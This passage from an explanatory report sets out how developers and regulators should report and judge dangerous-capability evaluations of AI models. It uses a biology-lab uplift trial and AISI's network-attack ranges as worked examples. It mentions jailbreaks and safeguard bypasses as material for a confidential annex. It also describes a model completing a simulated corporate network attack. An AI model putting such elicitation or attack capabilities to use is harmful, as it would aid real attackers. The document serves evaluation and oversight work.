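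The number of scenarios matters too, because rewordings of one scenario may not count as separate trials. If the testers had written only 130 scenarios and worded each in four ways, the upper limit could be as high as about 2.3%.

The sentence about repeated attempts also keeps readers from assuming that a low harm rate means a low risk from a persistent attacker. At a harm rate of 0.57%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 44% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The test doesn't show that the true rate is that high, but it can't rule it out.

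Few readers will finish the whole paragraph, and journalists will quote one sentence of it. The developer should therefore write that sentence itself and include the limit in it, because readers may never see a warning in the next sentence. It could write, "M-4's safeguards blocked all 520 single requests in our test, but we did not test repeated attempts."

### What belongs in a confidential annex

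Some details would help attackers or spoil the test, so a developer has good reason to keep them from the public. It has much less reason to keep them from a regulator. The Canadian guidance distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need the full details of a weakness in order to fix it. A report with a confidential annex can serve all of them:

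| Item | Public report | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | How experts wrote and checked them, with one example that leaves out dangerous details | The full set and the answer key |
| Elicitation | The kinds of methods, the staff time and the computing budget | The exact prompts, jailbreaks and code |
| Results | Counts, upper limits and the error rate of the marking | Transcripts of harmful answers |
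| Safeguards | Which ones were on during the test | How they work and how testers got past them |

Developers sometimes say they can't publish an example question because it would be dangerous or would end up in training data. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can remove details such as a pathogen's name, and that one question reveals far less than the whole benchmark. Even one example from a private test would show readers whether the model had to recall a fact or plan an experiment.

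McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. Under STREAM, such a statement can count as meeting a criterion. A statement that only confirms the body reviewed the annex gives the public almost no information, so the reviewer should also name the parts it checked, say how long it had, and state whether anything in the annex weakens the public conclusion.

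Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already have to give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, but they have to publish at most a summary. This works only if the summary includes the same limits as the full report. If testers had only four days, or the judge grading the answers missed a fifth of the harmful ones, the summary should include that, because it helps readers without helping attackers. Ronald Carden's conviction shows the danger of leaving such limits out. It rested partly on body hairs that the FBI had found were not distinctive enough to compare, and the prosecution withheld that finding.

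### Whether templates turn into box-ticking

A common worry is that developers will learn to fill in templates without improving their tests. The Canadian guidance warns that rigid formats can encourage gaming. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test can get full marks. Audit Cards also assess only reporting, and Staufer and colleagues would give full marks to a report that admits and justifies having had no outside review.

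It can make sense to give full marks to the report of a bad test, because the report is meant to let readers judge the test. A reader who learns that nobody reviewed the test can give it less weight. The danger is treating the total score as a safety rating, as with the scorecard for watermark detectors. A regulator can instead ask which missing item would most affect its decision.

Templates also take time to fill in, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that smaller evaluators may struggle with the extra work. A team with four days of access to a model can't spend two of them on paperwork. But a team that preregisters its test will already have filled in much of the template. A regulator could also limit the work by requiring a short core template for every test and the longer version only when a major decision depends on the result.

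A developer can also fill in a template dishonestly. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A template would not have stopped either company, but a specific false statement, such as "testers made 520 independent attempts", is much easier to check and punish than a vague one. Regulators would need the power to inspect the records behind a sample of reports, because otherwise dishonest developers would run little risk of getting caught.

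The hair cases raise a harder problem, because an expert can follow every rule about wording and still leave a jury with the wrong idea. A checklist applied only to the text can't detect this, but a regulator could test the report on readers. Before publication, ten officials who didn't work on the evaluation would read the summary and answer a few questions, such as whether M-4 knows how to help with a biological weapon, how often the safeguards might fail, and whether the result covers an attacker who keeps trying. If four of them think M-4 doesn't know how to help, the summary needs rewriting, even if it passes the checklist.

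Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and tend to read them at a high level. The first page therefore has to state the claim, its main limit and the changes to the model that would make the claim out of date.

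## Judging two published evaluations by these standards

Two evaluations published in 2026 show how these standards apply. In the first, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a biology laboratory, some with AI and some without. In the second, AISI had models attack a simulated company network, usually ten times each. The AISI test is smaller but supports a firmer conclusion, because showing that a model can do something takes less evidence than measuring how much difference AI makes.

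### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with a harmless virus. It randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions beyond safety training.

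The main outcome was the completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The procedure was unusually careful. The team registered its plan before the trial, and the staff who marked the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. An independent statistician assigned the groups using random numbers that NIST publishes, so outsiders can check that nobody rigged the assignment. After the laboratory work ended, the team lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus to a fifth of the original. It did this before learning who was in which group, so it could not have picked a threshold to favour one of them, which would normally be a serious concern with such a late change.

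A harder problem is that the models changed during the trial. The AI group got GPT-5 and then Claude Opus 4.1 in August, after much of the work was done, so the result applies to a changing set of models rather than any particular one.

### What the trial rules out

Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had little power. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

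The counts still provide some evidence. If AI made no difference, a split of four and five is about 2.4 times as probable as it would be if AI doubled the odds, and about six times as probable as it would be if AI tripled them. Both ratios are only "weak support" on the ENFSI scale.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better way to plan and read such trials. Researchers would first decide the smallest effect that would be worrying, such as a fivefold increase in success, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If they found no significant difference, they would then test whether the data rule out an effect of that size. The biology trial's interval ends at 2.62, so it rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling.

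A trial with a 95% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need about 440 people in each group. Recruiting that many is difficult even when the work is less demanding. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers invited over 7,000 people to a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and obtained 527 usable teams. These were divided among four domains and three conditions, for an average of about 44 teams in each comparison group.

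### Signs that AI helped a little

Other results from the trial favour the AI group. Its members were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. In addition, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (P = 0.025).

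Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. With it, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit happens to equal the one for the main outcome, but the two intervals are for different quantities. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%.

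A strict statistician would discount most of this because the team looked at many outcomes and didn't correct for their number. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for lenient corrections in safety research, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. The 1.42 gives a regulator good reason to run another trial, but it would be a poor basis for telling the public that AI makes novices 42% more successful.

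According to the abstract, the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. This claim is fair if "substantially" means fivefold. But a reader could easily take it to mean that AI made no difference, which the trial can't establish.

### What the trial leaves out

The trial tests physical work, which question benchmarks can't measure, but it covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. These choices made the work easier for both groups.

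The trial may also have understated how much AI can help a determined person. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model identify what went wrong. METR (2026) published a commentary by one of the trial's authors, who warns that people may be slow to learn to use the models well. However, participants who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells.

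A third group with an expert tutor would have been a useful positive control. Nine people completed the core tasks, so the tasks were possible, but nobody knows how many more would have finished in eight weeks with consistently good advice. If even a tutor had made little difference, the trial could hardly have detected help from AI.

The trial's independence is good but incomplete. Two of its three funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, had representatives on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the design, but a regulator should also ask whether the board could have blocked an alarming result.

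### How far the trial speaks to later models

The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. How weak depends on why AI didn't help more. If novices failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, better models might not change the result much, but if they failed because the models gave them bad advice, the result could soon be out of date.

Bad advice from the models at least partly explains the null result. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' transcripts for SecureBio and RAND and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. In one example, a model from mid-2025 recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model gets both right. The newer model's correct advice removes one cause of the null result, but good advice may still not be enough for someone who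 has never handled cells.

Computer-based tests suggest a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that accuracy was 4.16 times greater with AI and presents this result alongside the laboratory trial. The gap between the two studies is a reason not to use written tasks to predict either success or failure in the laboratory.

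Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating the uplift from new models by relating past trial results to benchmark scores. One laboratory trial isn't enough to fit such a relationship. The benchmarks may also be poor predictors, since some models already beat experts on them in 2025, when the trial found no significant uplift.

Experts' forecasts are not much more help. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with good forecasting records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the results came out, the median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to finish if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. They made that second forecast before the reanalysis found how much of the advice had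 been wrong, and the error in their first forecast is another reason not to rely on it.

A new laboratory trial would be far better evidence. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) said that the developer's own laboratory trials were still at an early stage. Reflection had run a small study in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, but they did no laboratory work and the result was not statistically significant. The study also compared Beam with another model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet alone, so it addresses how much risk Beam adds to what is already available. A small difference could mean that both models help a lot.

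The old trial's baseline may be its most lasting result. Experts had disagreed about how many novices could do this work without AI, and the virologists' median guess was 30%. The measured figure was 6.6%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 15%. A new trial should still have its own internet group, because its recruits may differ from the old trial's.

### The decision the biology trial could support

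| Standard | Strengths | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One main outcome, registered in advance | Covers novices with a ready-made laboratory and models from mid-2025 |
| Validity | Real laboratory work, marked by staff who didn't know the groups | Separate tasks, and no expert tutor as a positive control |
| Statistical weight | Rules out a fivefold increase in completion | Can't rule out a doubling |
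| Independence | An independent statistician assigned the groups | An industry body helped to fund the trial and had a seat on the board that authorised publication |
| Reproducibility | Public plan, randomisation program and analysis code | The models changed partway through |
| Reporting | Discloses the low power, the intervals and the changed thresholds | Readers may take "did not substantially increase" to mean "no effect" |

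In late 2025, the trial could have supported a decision not to impose new restrictions on hosted models to stop novices from building viruses. It would not have justified removing existing safeguards, because a doubling remained possible and the trial didn't cover people with more experience. Parry and colleagues' forecasters drew a similarly modest conclusion, lowering their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

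For a model released now, the trial mainly supports ordering a new trial. METR's commentary proposes running one about every six months, with cheaper benchmarks in between. It puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million and argues that adding another model costs little once the participants are there. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, which excludes most releases of a model's weights.

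### AISI's network-attack range

Before it built Zero Energy, AISI used an easier range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

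Three completions are enough to establish that the model can finish this range. A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but it is very unlikely to complete a chain of 32 steps by luck even once, let alone three times. A faulty scorer could still record a false success, so an auditor should read the three transcripts. If they confirm the completions, the seven failures don't weaken the claim.

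The failures do affect the estimated success rate. With three successes in ten independent attempts, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Even the low end could worry a regulator, because at a 7% success rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. At 30%, they would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Nobody was defending the test range, however, and a real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

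AISI also has to restore the range fully before each attempt, or the attempts aren't independent. A separate RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reports that one model saved time by using another model's progress on the same target.

AISI keeps its conclusion close to what it tested. It says Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. AISI can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI is equally careful about the model's failure to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI doesn't conclude that it is bad at attacking industrial systems.

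### Whether the newer version is better

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. AISI correctly describes the newer version's cyber results as "stronger", but they don't establish that the version itself is better at this task.

The exact 95% interval for six in ten is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the older version's 7% to 65%. Overlap alone doesn't show whether the versions differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. If both versions were equally able, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time. The difference in their true success rates could plausibly be anything from 12 percentage points in the older version's favour to 60 in the newer one's.

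Cooling Tower adds some evidence of improvement, because the newer version finished it in three of ten attempts. AISI's April post doesn't say how many attempts the older version made. If it also made ten, the newer version accounted for nine of the twelve completions across both ranges, and two equally able versions would produce a split at least that favourable to the newer one only about 3% of the time. This makes an improvement more believable, although nobody had specified the combined comparison beforehand.

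Concluding that the versions are equally capable would be just as wrong, because the results on The Last Ones are also compatible with a success rate that has more than doubled. If a developer bears the burden of persuasion, it can't show that the old review still applies to its newer version merely by pointing out that the difference isn't statistically significant.

The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that sceptics of the claims about Mythos Preview pointed to GPT-5.5's similar results on various cyber benchmarks. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, GPT-5.5 and the older version of Mythos Preview each finished three of ten attempts, while the newer version finished six. Someone who doesn't specify the version could use these results to argue either that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview or that it falls short, and ten attempts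 each are too few to settle the question.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each version. It could learn more from fewer attempts by comparing how many steps each attempt completed, since stopping at step 31 is more impressive than stopping at step 5. AISI reports the average number of steps, but this comparison would also require the number for each attempt.

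### The decision the range could support

| Standard | Strengths | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A model can finish an attack on a small, weakly defended network | Assumes that the attacker already has access |
| Validity | The model has to carry out a long attack without human help | No active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms |
| Statistical weight | Three completions establish the capability in this setting | Ten attempts give a rough rate and can't rank the two versions |
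| Independence | A government body built the range and ran the tests | AISI needs Anthropic's cooperation to test its models before release |
| Reproducibility | AISI used the same range for several models and published a description of it | Another team would need the range and the same two versions of the model |
| Reporting | Gives the number of attempts, the computing budget and the main differences from real networks | Gives no intervals for the completion rates |

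The April result justifies AISI's advice that organisations install security updates, control who has access and keep good logs. It could also support requiring Anthropic to keep safeguards on the model against its use in unauthorised attacks, because the capability was real and many small organisations have weak defences. A regulator would still have to test those safeguards separately, since a model's success at an attack AISI told it to carry out reveals little about how it would respond to a criminal.

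The result doesn't support a claim that well-defended companies were at risk. RAND and AISI both concluded that tests without defenders were becoming too easy to distinguish the best models. AISI's later success with Zero Energy came closer to showing whether well-defended companies were at risk, but didn't settle it, because that range had no security team either.
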